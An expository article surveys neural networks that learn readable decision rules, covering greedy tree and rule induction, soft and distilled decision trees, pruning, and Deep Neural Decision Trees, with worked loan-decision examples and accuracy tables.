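# Neural networks that learn explicit decision rules: interpretability, feature relevance and pruning

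## Decision trees, if-then rules and why networks find them hard to learn

A decision tree sends an input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. People who work with tabular data (one row per customer or patient, one column per feature) value trees because they can trace any decision back through the tests that led to it. They can't do this with a neural network, because it computes predictions through layers of weighted sums, and even a small network has thousands of weights that mean little on their own. Some researchers have therefore built networks that learn by gradient descent, like other networks, but that people can read after training as a tree, a list of if-then rules or a logical formula.

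### One loan decision in three forms

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives a small tree, trained on simulated data, for a bank that must approve or deny credit:

```
existing loan?
  yes: deny
  no:  balance at least 10,354.5?
         no:  deny
         yes: age above 26.5?
                no:  deny
                yes: approve
```

Each test is a condition; some papers say predicate or literal. The same decision also fits into a rule list, an ordered series of if-then-else rules in which the first rule that holds decides:

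```
if existing loan, then deny
else if balance below 10,354.5, then deny
else if age at most 26.5, then deny
else approve
```

A rule set has no order. Any rule that holds triggers the prediction, and a default covers everyone else:

```
if no existing loan and balance at least 10,354.5 and age above 26.5, then approve
(deny when no rule holds)
```

All three give the same answer for every applicant, but they read differently. The third line of the list applies only to applicants who didn't match the first two, so a reader has to keep those lines in mind, while the corresponding rule in the set can be read on its own. Reordering the first three rules in this list wouldn't change any decisions, because they all deny. Order would matter in a list that began "if balance at least 10,354.5, then approve" and continued "else if existing loan, then deny". Swapping those two lines would change the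 decision from approve to deny for an applicant who meets both conditions.

Every test in the loan tree compares one feature with one threshold. This is called a single-feature split, or in many papers an axis-aligned split, because its boundary on a plot runs parallel to an axis. An oblique split tests a weighted sum, for instance whether 0.7 times the balance (in tens of thousands) plus 0.02 times the age exceeds 1.3. One oblique split can replace many single-feature splits, but it is harder to read, and Marton notes that people struggle with explanations that involve more than three dimensions. The hidden units of an ordinary network compute weighted sums of all their inputs, so the network produces oblique boundaries by default and needs an extra constraint to produce single-feature ones.

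### Greedy learning

The usual way to learn a tree is to pick the best first test, divide the data, and repeat on each part. CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, scores each test by how much purer it makes the two resulting groups. For classification it uses Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares and equals 0 when a group contains a single class. Marton works through the first step on 20 invented Titanic passengers, of whom 7 survived. The starting impurity is 1 − 0.35² − 0.65² = 0.455. Dividing by fare gives 11 passengers with 4 survivors and 9 with 3, and the average impurity barely changes. Dividing at age 18.5 gives 4 young passengers with 3 survivors and 16 older ones with 4. Both groups have an impurity of 0.375, which is 0.080 below the starting value. No other test lowers impurity more, so age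 18.5 becomes the root, and CART then treats the two groups as separate problems.

The procedure never revisits the root, and each test is the best one only given the tests above it. Marton's finished CART tree classified 85% of the training passengers correctly, while a variant that looks one step further ahead before each split reached 90%. The difference is one passenger, in a dataset Marton designed to bring out such differences. A dataset of real heart-attack patients provides a better example. CART first tests a score for the motion of the heart wall, the best single predictor of one-year survival. A tree trained without the greedy order first tests for fluid around the heart, then tests wall motion with a different threshold on each side, and predicts markedly better. Greedy methods are still used because finding the best possible tree is NP-hard and the number of candidates grows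 exponentially with depth.

RIPPER, from *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995), applies the same approach to rules. It puts two thirds of the examples into a growing set and the rest into a pruning set. Starting from an empty rule, it repeatedly adds the most informative condition until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set. It then cuts conditions off the end of the rule to maximise (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers in the pruning set. It deletes every example the rule covers before starting on the next rule, so each later rule depends on which examples the earlier ones left.

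After the first round of learning, RIPPER revisits each rule in turn, grows a replacement and an extended version, and keeps whichever of the three gives the most compact description of the data. With this pass, and a few new rules for positives still uncovered, error fell on 28 of 37 benchmark problems and rose on 7, which suggests that some choices made in the first round had increased the error. RIPPER still revises only one rule at a time, while the others stay fixed. It is also very fast, so any network proposed as a simpler way to obtain rules has to compete with its speed. In Cohen's tests, it processed 500,000 noisy examples in 61 minutes of computing time on 1990s hardware.

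### Why a hard test stops gradient descent

Gradient descent could in principle avoid the greedy order because it adjusts all of a model's parameters at once. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures the model's error. This requires the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, but a hard test has no useful slope because its output is exactly 0 or 1.

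If a model tests for "balance at least 10,354.5" and wrongly approves an applicant with a balance of 12,000, raising the threshold to 10,400 or even 11,000 leaves the test's output at 1, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The output jumps to 0 only when the threshold passes 12,000. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) points out that the derivative is 0 almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so gradients never flow. Backpropagation computes the slope for each parameter by multiplying the slopes along the chain from the loss back to that parameter. A zero slope at the test makes the product zero for every parameter whose chain passes through it, including those in any image-processing layers that feed the test.

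Gradient descent can still train the predictions in the leaves, because the loss changes smoothly with them, but it cannot train the thresholds. The choice of feature is even harder to learn, because there are no intermediate options between "test the balance" and "test the age".

### Two remedies: falling temperature and the straight-through estimator

One remedy replaces the hard test with a soft one, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The standard choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

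$$\sigma\left(\frac{x-t}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-t)/T}}$$

Here x is the feature, t is the threshold and T is the temperature, which sets how soft the test is. Balances are in units of 10,000. Of the two applicants, one has a balance 5,000 above the threshold and the other 100 above it. The slopes in the table are the size of the change in output per unit change in the threshold.

| Temperature | Output, 5,000 above | Slope, 5,000 above | Slope, 100 above |
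|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 2.49 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 19.7 |

At temperature 1, both applicants influence the threshold, but the test barely separates them. At 0.01, the test is almost hard, and only applicants right next to the threshold can still move it. Annealing means starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. If the temperature falls too quickly, thresholds get stuck wherever they happen to be.

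Turning the trained soft model into strict rules, a step called hardening, can change its decisions. A soft test sends an input down both branches and averages the results. Suppose the "yes" branch ends in a prediction of 0.55, the "no" branch in 0, and the bank approves anything above 0.5. At temperature 1, the "yes" branch gets a weight of 0.62 for the applicant 5,000 above the threshold, so the soft model predicts 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34, a denial. The hardened rule predicts 0.55, an approval. At temperature 0.1, the soft model predicts 0.546 and the two agree. Soft decision trees, which keep soft tests throughout, have the same gap.

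The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by using the hard test for predictions during training as well, and a smooth substitute only to calculate the slope. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Suppose the model approves an applicant who is 500 above the threshold and should have been denied. The output is 1 and the right answer is 0, so with half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 1. The true slope with respect to the threshold is 0, so the threshold would not move. The crudest version of the estimator treats the output as if it fell by one unit for every unit the threshold rose. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold then rises by 0.1 units, or 1,000, to 11,354.5, and the test denies the applicant. If the substitute is a sigmoid at temperature 0.1 instead, the threshold rises by 2,350.

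These substitutes behave quite differently further from the threshold. An applicant 5,000 above it still pulls it by 1,000 under the crude version but by only about 66 under the sigmoid. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes the use of *straight-through* for several methods, since some authors mean a constant slope of 1 and others an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of the unit. The choice can affect accuracy considerably. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), using the constant-slope version in the hidden layer held test accuracy below roughly 93%, while using another estimator there, and still using straight-through in the output layer, gave more than 98%. With any of these substitutes, the slope is not that of the model's actual loss, so a step along it may increase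 that loss.

### Any tree is already a network

Any decision tree whose tests each use a single feature can be converted into a neural network with two hidden layers. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) gives the exact weights and traces the idea back to work by Sethi in 1990. The first hidden layer has one unit per test, the second has one unit per leaf, and the output layer returns the prediction of the active leaf.

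The part of the loan tree that handles applicants without a loan has two tests and three leaves. Its first layer computes

- u₁ = +1 if the balance is at least 10,354.5, otherwise −1
- u₂ = +1 if the age is at least 26.5, otherwise −1

Each leaf unit adds up the tests on its path, weighting each by +1 where the path takes the "yes" branch and −1 where it takes the "no" branch. It then adds an offset of −ℓ + ½, where ℓ is the number of tests on the path, and outputs +1 if the total is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

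| Leaf | Total | Balance 12,000, age 30 | Balance 12,000, age 22 | Balance 5,000, age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low balance | −u₁ − 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | **0.5** |
| B: high balance, young | u₁ − u₂ − 1.5 | −1.5 | **0.5** | −3.5 |
| C: high balance, older | u₁ + u₂ − 1.5 | **0.5** | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The offset ensures that exactly one total is positive for each applicant. If all ℓ tests agree with the path, the total is ½, and a single disagreement lowers it by 2, which makes it negative. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) prints the offset as −(ℓ − 1)/2, which works for paths of one or two tests but not for paths of three, where an input that fails one test scores exactly 0 and activates the wrong leaf.

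Suppose the leaves should predict repayment rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. In the output layer, each leaf unit's weight is half its rate, and the offset is half the sum of the rates, 0.65. For the 30-year-old, the output is ½(−0.1 − 0.3 + 0.9) + 0.65 = 0.9, the correct rate.

A network can represent a tree, but it is hard to reach the necessary weights by training and to keep them during further training. Biau and colleagues start from a finished tree, replace the hard units with smooth ones and train further to improve prediction. Once the second-layer weights drift away from +1 and −1, a leaf unit no longer simply tests whether all of its conditions hold, and the network can no longer be read as the original tree.

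An ordinary network does not start with this wiring. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies the simplest kind, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Kumar asks how large the weights must be for such a network to represent a hard box, the region that one leaf of a tree cuts out. The measure is Radon total variation, roughly the smallest total size of weights with which an infinitely wide network of this kind can produce the function. With one input feature, the Radon total variation of a step or ramp comes down to how much its slope changes in total. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width w has slope 1/w, and the slope changes by that amount twice, so the total is 2/w. That is 20 for a width of 0.1, 200 for 0.01, and infinite for a hard step.

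Kumar proves that the cost of a hard box is infinite in any number of dimensions. Replacing the hard tests with sigmoids leaves the cost infinite at every temperature if the tests involve two or more different features. Blurring the whole box evenly in all directions makes the cost finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features. More depth, or weights that grow without limit, would avoid this problem.

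A shallow network can still classify well. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite cost that equals 1 inside the box and falls below 1 outside it, so thresholding the score at 1 recovers the box exactly. High accuracy on a rule-shaped problem is therefore weak evidence that the network's score has the shape of the rule. In Kumar's experiments on a box in five dimensions, a weight-based proxy for the cost rose from 24.1 with 8 hidden units to 374.8 with 256. Wider networks also have more weights to add up, so these figures are weaker evidence than the theorems.

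### What "interpretable" can mean

Authors use "interpretable" for at least three properties. Sometimes the rules are the model itself, and the written-out tree computes every prediction. Sometimes the rules only approximate a model that remains in use. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many slight variations of one input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The relevant measure is then fidelity, which is how closely the simple model's predictions match the network's. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, who use a tree-shaped network as the simple model, score fidelity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and negative values are worse than always guessing the average.

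The remaining property is whether a reader can follow the rules. A tree with a thousand leaves is an exact explanation of itself, but most readers cannot follow it. The rules from a hardened network are the model if the bank deploys them, but they are an approximation if the bank keeps the soft network running and shows customers the rules. In that case, some customers will read a reason for a decision that the network did not make.

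Some networks learn rules directly, while other methods extract rules from an ordinary network after training. An extraction method leaves the network unchanged and fits a tree or rules to its behaviour. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists several such methods, including ANN-DT (1999). *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a network self-interpretable if its own structure produces the explanation along with the prediction, rather than a separate explainer producing it afterwards. It counts rule-based networks as one of five self-interpretable families. Networks that learn rules are attractive because training shapes the rules themselves, and because the rules can be part of a larger network and train with it, which is not possible with CART or RIPPER.

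Those who build such networks claim that people can check the rules, which requires the rules to be the model itself and to be short enough to follow. They also claim that the model shows which inputs matter. A feature that appears in no test in the loan tree has no effect on the tree's decision, but it may still be relevant to the outcome. For example, income may track the balance so closely that the tree only had to test one of them, and retraining on slightly different data might produce a tree that tests the other.

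The third claim is that the result is simpler to build or run than the alternatives. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves but needs only ten comparisons for each input. The network version of the same tree evaluates all 1,023 tests every time, so someone has to write the rules out and run them instead of the network to get down to ten.

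## Soft decision trees: copying a network into a tree, then pruning it

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried to combine a neural network's accuracy with a tree's readability by training a network, then using its predictions to train a tree. They meant the tree to replace the network, so that each prediction would actually be based on the tests along the tree's paths. They chose soft oblique tests, which let them fix the tree's size in advance and train all the tests at once by gradient descent.

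### A filter at every node

Their main dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. At each inner node, the tree multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned offset, and passes the total through a sigmoid. The output is the probability of taking the right branch:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

Here wᵢ holds the node's weights, bᵢ is its offset, and β is the inverse of the temperature, so a larger β brings the test closer to a yes-or-no decision. Frosst and Hinton call the weights a filter, which a reader can view as an image because there is one weight per pixel. Each leaf holds a probability for each digit. Training adjusts these probabilities, but afterwards they are the same for every input.

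The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on its path. Suppose a small tree classifies images as 3s or 8s. For one image, the root goes right with probability 0.6. Its left child goes left with probability 0.95, and its right child goes left with probability 0.55.

| Leaf | Path probability | Chance of a 3 | Chance of an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
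| left, right | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right, left | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| right, right | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The loss is the sum of the leaves' cross-entropies with the right answer, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. When the right answer is a single digit, a leaf's cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of its probability for that digit. If the image is an 8, the four leaves have cross-entropies of 2.30, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, and the weighted sum is 0.98. The first leaf contributes almost nine tenths of that, so gradient descent mainly changes the filters to send this image to other leaves. This account follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed formula also takes the logarithm of a negative quantity (−0.98 in this example), so it has no real value.

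Trees trained with this loss alone tended to get stuck. When a node sends nearly every image the same way, its sigmoid is almost flat, and its filter gets almost no gradient. Frosst and Hinton therefore penalise uneven use of the two branches. For each node they compute α, the average probability of going right, weighting each image by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty is −½ log α − ½ log(1 − α), which is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for a 90/10 split and 2.31 for a 99/1 split.

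An even split makes less sense further down, where a node may only have to separate two digits, one of them much more common than the other. They therefore halve the penalty's strength at each level of depth, so a node seven levels below the root gets 1/128 of the root's penalty. They also average α over more batches at deeper nodes, because fewer images in each training batch reach them. Test accuracy was much better with both adjustments.

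### Distillation: learning from a network's probabilities

A picture of a 2 is labelled only "2", but a trained network also gives small probabilities to the other digits. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes one 2 with a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 with these figures reversed. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but probabilities this small barely affect the loss.

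Their remedy is to divide the network's raw class scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. This temperature is separate from the one in the tree's tests but has a similar softening effect. With raw scores of 10, 4 and 1 for the digits 2, 3 and 7, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001. At temperature 5 they are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. A second model, the student, then learns to match these softened probabilities, which they call soft targets. They call the procedure distillation and credit an earlier version to Rich Caruana and collaborators.

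In their MNIST experiment, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also matched the soft targets of a larger network, which made 67. They also trained a student on soft targets for every digit except 3. After they raised the student's offset for 3s by an amount chosen on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the test 3s, although it had never trained on one. Researchers still use distillation for new kinds of readable model, as in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026).

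A tree especially needs the extra information because every test divides the data. At depth 8, a tree has 256 leaves, so each gets an average of 234 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and the lower nodes overfit easily. Frosst and Hinton trained their trees on a mix of the true labels and the network's predictions, and compared them with trees trained on labels alone. They used MNIST, Connect4 (positions in the board game, labeled with the final result) and Letter (numerical measurements of printed capital letters).

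| Dataset | Tree depth | Tree, labels only | Tree, distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |

Distillation closed about half the gap to the teacher on MNIST but only a sixth on Letter. On Connect4, even without a teacher, the soft tree did better than an earlier tree trained by gradient descent, which had reached 77.45% at depth 20.

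Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, though the possible range of fidelity can be calculated from the accuracies. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the distilled tree made 324 errors and the network 79, so the two disagreed on at least 245 images and at most 403. Fidelity was therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%. The same calculation for Letter gives 76.9% to 85.1%, which is too low for the tree to serve as an explanation of its teachers. It has to be judged as a model in its own right, and it is 15 points less accurate than they are. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, measured fidelity directly for a 100-leaf tree that copies a power grid control network. The tree's first choice of action matched the network's in 78.3% of test states.

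Newer methods get comparable accuracy without a teacher. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) build a network whose trainable weights are exactly the weights of a hard oblique tree. The other weights are fixed, and the network's highest-scoring class is always the class the hard tree would predict. Ordinary gradient descent therefore trains the hard tree directly, with no soft tests to harden afterwards and no straight-through estimator. At depth 8, their trees reach 96.16% on MNIST and 82.03% on Connect4. On Letter they reach 89.19% at depth 10, one level deeper than the 2017 tree and 8 points more accurate. The training and test splits may differ from those of 2017, so small differences mean little. But the result on Letter suggests that much of the soft tree's lower accuracy came from the way it was trained, and that a teacher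 only partly made up for this.

### How much there is to read on one path

Frosst and Hinton argue that a person can understand a prediction by looking at the filters between the root and the leaf. Their best example is one of the lowest nodes in a tree of depth 4, where only 3s and 8s remain and the filter responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. On Connect4, the root's filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

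In both examples the inputs are naturally laid out as a picture, but the reported accuracies come from deeper trees. A single path in the depth-8 MNIST tree has 8 filters of 784 weights each, 6,272 weights in total, and a filter near the root has to divide ten digits into two groups that may have no simple description. The filters for Letter compute weighted sums of 16 measurements, which don't form a picture.

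The path also explains a prediction less completely than it appears to. Averaging all leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, was marginally more accurate, but then every prediction depends on all 255 filters, or about 200,000 weights. Frosst and Hinton therefore use only the most probable leaf. In the small tree above, that is the first leaf, with a probability of 0.38, so the prediction is a 3. Averaging gives a 56% chance of an 8. A hard version of the same tree would go right at the root, then left, and also predict an 8.

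So the explanation for the 3 would include "went left at the root", although the root gave the right branch a higher probability. Deeper trees can make this worse. If each of eight tests on a path gives its branch a probability of 0.8, the leaf at the end has a probability of 0.17, and the explanation leaves out the 83% on other leaves. Tests with probabilities closer to 0 or 1 reduce the problem, which is one reason for the factor β.

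Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, measured how widely soft nodes spread their weights across features. The measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each feature's share of a node's total absolute weight. Ten equal shares give 10, while shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.5. The nodes of an ordinary soft tree averaged 45.28 on 64-pixel images of digits and 8.94 on a wine dataset with 13 features. Yang then added a penalty that favours a few dominant features, and the averages fell to 9.06 on the digits and 1.54 on the wine data.

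Accuracy on wine fell from 100% to 93.9%, about two more errors on a test set of 36. On digits it rose from 92.3% to 94.6%, but an ordinary penalty on squared weights raised it to 96.0% while leaving the weights almost as spread out as before, so the gain on digits is not evidence that concentrating the weights helps accuracy. The tree still averages its leaves, so each digit prediction depends on all 63 nodes. Yang did not test whether people found the new nodes easier to follow. Marton compared diagrams of soft trees and hard single-feature trees for the same control task and judged the hard ones substantially more readable.

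Filter weights are also an uncertain guide to feature relevance because, as Yang notes, their size depends on how the features are scaled. Recording a bank balance in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars divides its weight by 10,000 without changing any decisions.

On ordinary tabular data, a soft tree may not be worth the extra effort to interpret. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, reimplemented the tree at depth 3 and tested it on seven clinical datasets. Its average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary tree of the same depth and 0.88 for logistic regression. Logistic regression has only one weighted sum to interpret, while the soft tree has seven, one at each decision node. The soft tree also took 30 to 60 seconds to run on a graphics processor,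 while the other methods took a few seconds.

### Removing weights and branches

A soft oblique tree is hard to read because each example follows too many paths and each node has too many weights. Hardening the tree limits each example to one path, and pruning can reduce the number of weights. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) prune a hard tree while training it. They adjust the nodes in turn. At each node, they check which branch currently gives the lower loss for each training example that reaches it, then fit a small classifier to send the examples to their better branches.

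The classifier's loss includes an L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. A node whose weights are all zero sends every example the same way, so it can be deleted. The trees copy only the last layers of an image network and take the features from its earlier layers as inputs. The tree shows which of these features lead to which class, but a reader still has to find out what each feature responds to.

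Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, start from a soft tree and simplify it after training. The tree decides each year whether to leave a steel girder bridge alone, maintain it, repair it, rehabilitate it or replace it. Its inputs are the proportions of girders in each of four condition states, from best to worst. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which tries actions in a simulation and adjusts the tree to reduce the total cost, including the risk of failure.

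After training, they harden every test and keep only the most likely action in each leaf, a step they call freezing. To measure how much freezing reduces accuracy, they first used a tree with 63 tests to classify 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes. The test set had 2,000 points.

| Temperature in training | Soft tree | Frozen tree | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
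| fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% | 397 |
| fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% | 145 |
| fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% | 30 |
| lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% | 1 |
| lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% | 1 |

Freezing did little harm to a tree trained at 0.01 throughout, but that tree had learned poorly. Starting at 1 and annealing gave the best soft tree and the best frozen tree. An ordinary network reached 97.80% on the same data, about 6 percentage points ahead of the tree. Greedily trained trees scored below 60%, but they had at most 15 tests.

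The pruning has three steps. The first removes any node whose weights are all tiny relative to its offset, because the offset alone then decides the test. The second uses a linear program, a standard method for testing whether a set of inequalities has a solution, to find paths that no input can follow. If one test on a path requires x₁ + x₂ to exceed 5 and a later one requires it to be at most 0, this step removes everything below the later branch. The third step merges two neighbouring leaves that give the same answer.

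Only the first step should be able to change a decision, but the printed procedure for the second contains a mistake. When it follows a right branch, it reverses every condition on the path instead of only the newest one, so a literal implementation could delete branches that inputs reach. The pruned tree's performance is therefore better evidence of the second step's effect than the argument that the step is harmless.

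For the bridge problem, Moayyedi and Yang lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01 in 100 stages, multiplying it by 0.955 each time, with one batch of simulated runs per stage. They also applied an L1 penalty with a strength of 0.01 during training. A strength of 0.1 more than doubled the cost of the resulting policy. The pruning threshold was 0.001. The tree began with 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, and after pruning it had one test and two leaves:

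```
if 5.72 × (share in best state) − 0.663 × (share in second state) ≤ 3.88
  then repair
  else maintain
```

Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average cost was 1,540.66 for a neural network, 1,577.03 for the soft tree and 1,594.28 for the pruned tree. Freezing and pruning together added 1.1% to the soft tree's cost, and the pruned tree cost 3.5% more than the network. Costs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 640 to 730, so each average is uncertain by more than 20 units and the 17-unit difference between the two trees could be due to chance.

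Removing 1,022 of 1,023 tests with so little loss of performance is impressive, but it also means that this problem had a very simple solution nearly as good as the network's. A search over three numbers might have found that solution without a soft tree. The result is weak evidence that pruning would preserve a policy that needs dozens of tests.

Even this one rule is easy to misread. Because the shares can't add up to more than 1, the cut-off for the share of girders in the best state always lies between 68% and 71%, so the second weight hardly matters. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best state is more common than the second, but for a bridge with 60% of its girders in the best state and 40% in the second, the left side of the rule is 3.17 and the result is a repair. A single-feature test, "repair if less than about 70% is in the best state", would make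 almost the same decisions and be much harder to misunderstand.

People can also edit a tree this small. Moayyedi and Yang added a rule that an agency might impose, requiring rehabilitation whenever more than 10% of the girders are in the worst state. In 1,000 new runs, the average cost was 1,560.96 with the extra rule and 1,590.86 without it.

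## Deep Neural Decision Trees: learned cut points and ignored features

A test on a single feature is easier to read than a weighted sum, as the bridge rule shows. But a network that learns such tests normally has to pick a feature for each one, and that choice is hard to learn by gradient descent. *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) avoids the choice by testing every feature. Each feature gets its own thresholds, called cut points, and training adjusts both the cut points and the predictions in the leaves. Some cut points end up outside the range of the data, where they do not split the data. Yang and colleagues treat this as a form of pruning and use it to rank the features.

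### Soft bins

With n cut points, β₁ to βₙ in rising order, a feature's values fall into n + 1 bins. For an input value x, the model computes one score per bin:

$$o_i = i\,x - (\beta_1 + \dots + \beta_{i-1})$$

A softmax then divides the scores by the temperature τ, exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives each bin a share of the input. Bin i + 1 scores x − βᵢ more than bin i. The scores therefore rise from one bin to the next while x is above the cut point between them, and fall after that, so the bin that contains x has the highest score.

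Yang and colleagues illustrate this with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, which give the scores x, 2x − 0.33 and 3x − 0.99. At x = 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51.

| Temperature | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.66 | Above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.371 | 0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.722 | 0.146 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000004 | 0.9999998 | 0.0000001 |

At temperature 1, the middle bin barely has the largest share, although x is right in the middle of it. At 0.01, the binning is effectively hard. With a single cut point, the upper bin's share is σ((x − β)/τ), the same soft test as in the loan example.

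Training can push one cut point past another, so the model sorts them before every prediction. Without sorting, cut points stored as 0.66 and 0.33 would give the scores x, 2x − 0.66 and 3x − 0.99. The middle bin could never have the highest score, because x would have to be both above 0.66 and below 0.33, and the feature would behave as if it had one cut point at 0.495. Sorting only changes the order of the cut points, so gradients still reach each one.

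A setting of the weights corresponds to a specific decision tree only when the bins are hard, although Yang and colleagues write that any setting does. At higher temperatures, every prediction is a blend of leaves, as in other soft trees. Yang and colleagues suggest annealing or a straight-through variant for hard decisions.

### Every combination of bins is a leaf

The model builds its leaves with a Kronecker product, which multiplies every bin share of one feature by every bin share of the next. In the loan decision, suppose each feature has one cut point, balances are in units of 10,000, ages are in units of ten years and the temperature is 0.1. For an applicant without a loan, aged 30 and with a balance of 12,000, the shares are 0.993 for "no loan", 0.838 for "high balance" and 0.971 for "older". The leaf that combines all three has a share of 0.993 × 0.838 × 0.971 = 0.81, and the other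 seven leaves divide the remaining 0.19. Each leaf has one trainable score per class, and the prediction is the sum of these scores weighted by the leaf shares.

The original loan tree had four leaves, and this version has eight. Four of them cover applicants who already have a loan, and all four deny, because the model has to cross every bin of one feature with every bin of the others even where the answer is already settled. It is really a grid, and the grid grows exponentially:

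| Features | Leaves, one cut point each | Leaves, two cut points each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 531,441 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 billion |
| 54 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

The grid has more leaves than data long before it becomes too large for a computer. One of the datasets Yang and colleagues use lists 714 Titanic passengers with 10 features, so at least 310 of the 1,024 leaves contain no passenger. The scores in an empty leaf come from random starting values and from the small shares of passengers in other leaves that leak into it while the bins are soft. A reader can't tell that the leaf is empty by looking at its prediction, which looks like any other. Yang and colleagues note that the number of non-empty leaves grows much more slowly than the total and that an implementation could exploit this, but theirs doesn't.

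For data with more than 12 features, Yang and colleagues switch to a forest of ten trees, each built on ten randomly chosen features, and take a majority vote. Each prediction then comes from ten of the forest's 10,240 leaves, and the ten paths may lead to different classes. They acknowledge that using a forest sacrifices interpretability. With 54 features, each feature also has a 13% chance of appearing in no tree, so the forest omits about seven features on average, regardless of their relevance.

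Marton also objects that the grid can't test the same feature twice on one path with different thresholds. This is true when each feature has only one cut point. In the tree for heart-attack patients, the threshold for wall motion depends on whether there is fluid around the heart. A grid can reproduce this with two cut points for wall motion, but it needs six leaves instead of four. Every cut point also applies across the whole grid, so a threshold that matters for one small group of patients divides everyone else too.

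### Accuracy on fourteen datasets

Yang and colleagues compared the model, with one cut point per feature, to an ordinary decision tree and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The figures are test accuracy in percent, and an asterisk marks datasets where they used a forest.

| Dataset | Features | Deep Neural Decision Tree | Ordinary tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
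| Haberman's Survival | 3 | 70.9 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 91.6 |
| Titanic | 10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 9 | 94.9 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| Pima Indian Diabetes | 8 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 64.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 98.6 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| Poker Hand | 11 | 50.0 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| Flight Delay | 9 | 78.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| HR Evaluation | 9 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 76.1 |
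| German Credit* | 20 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
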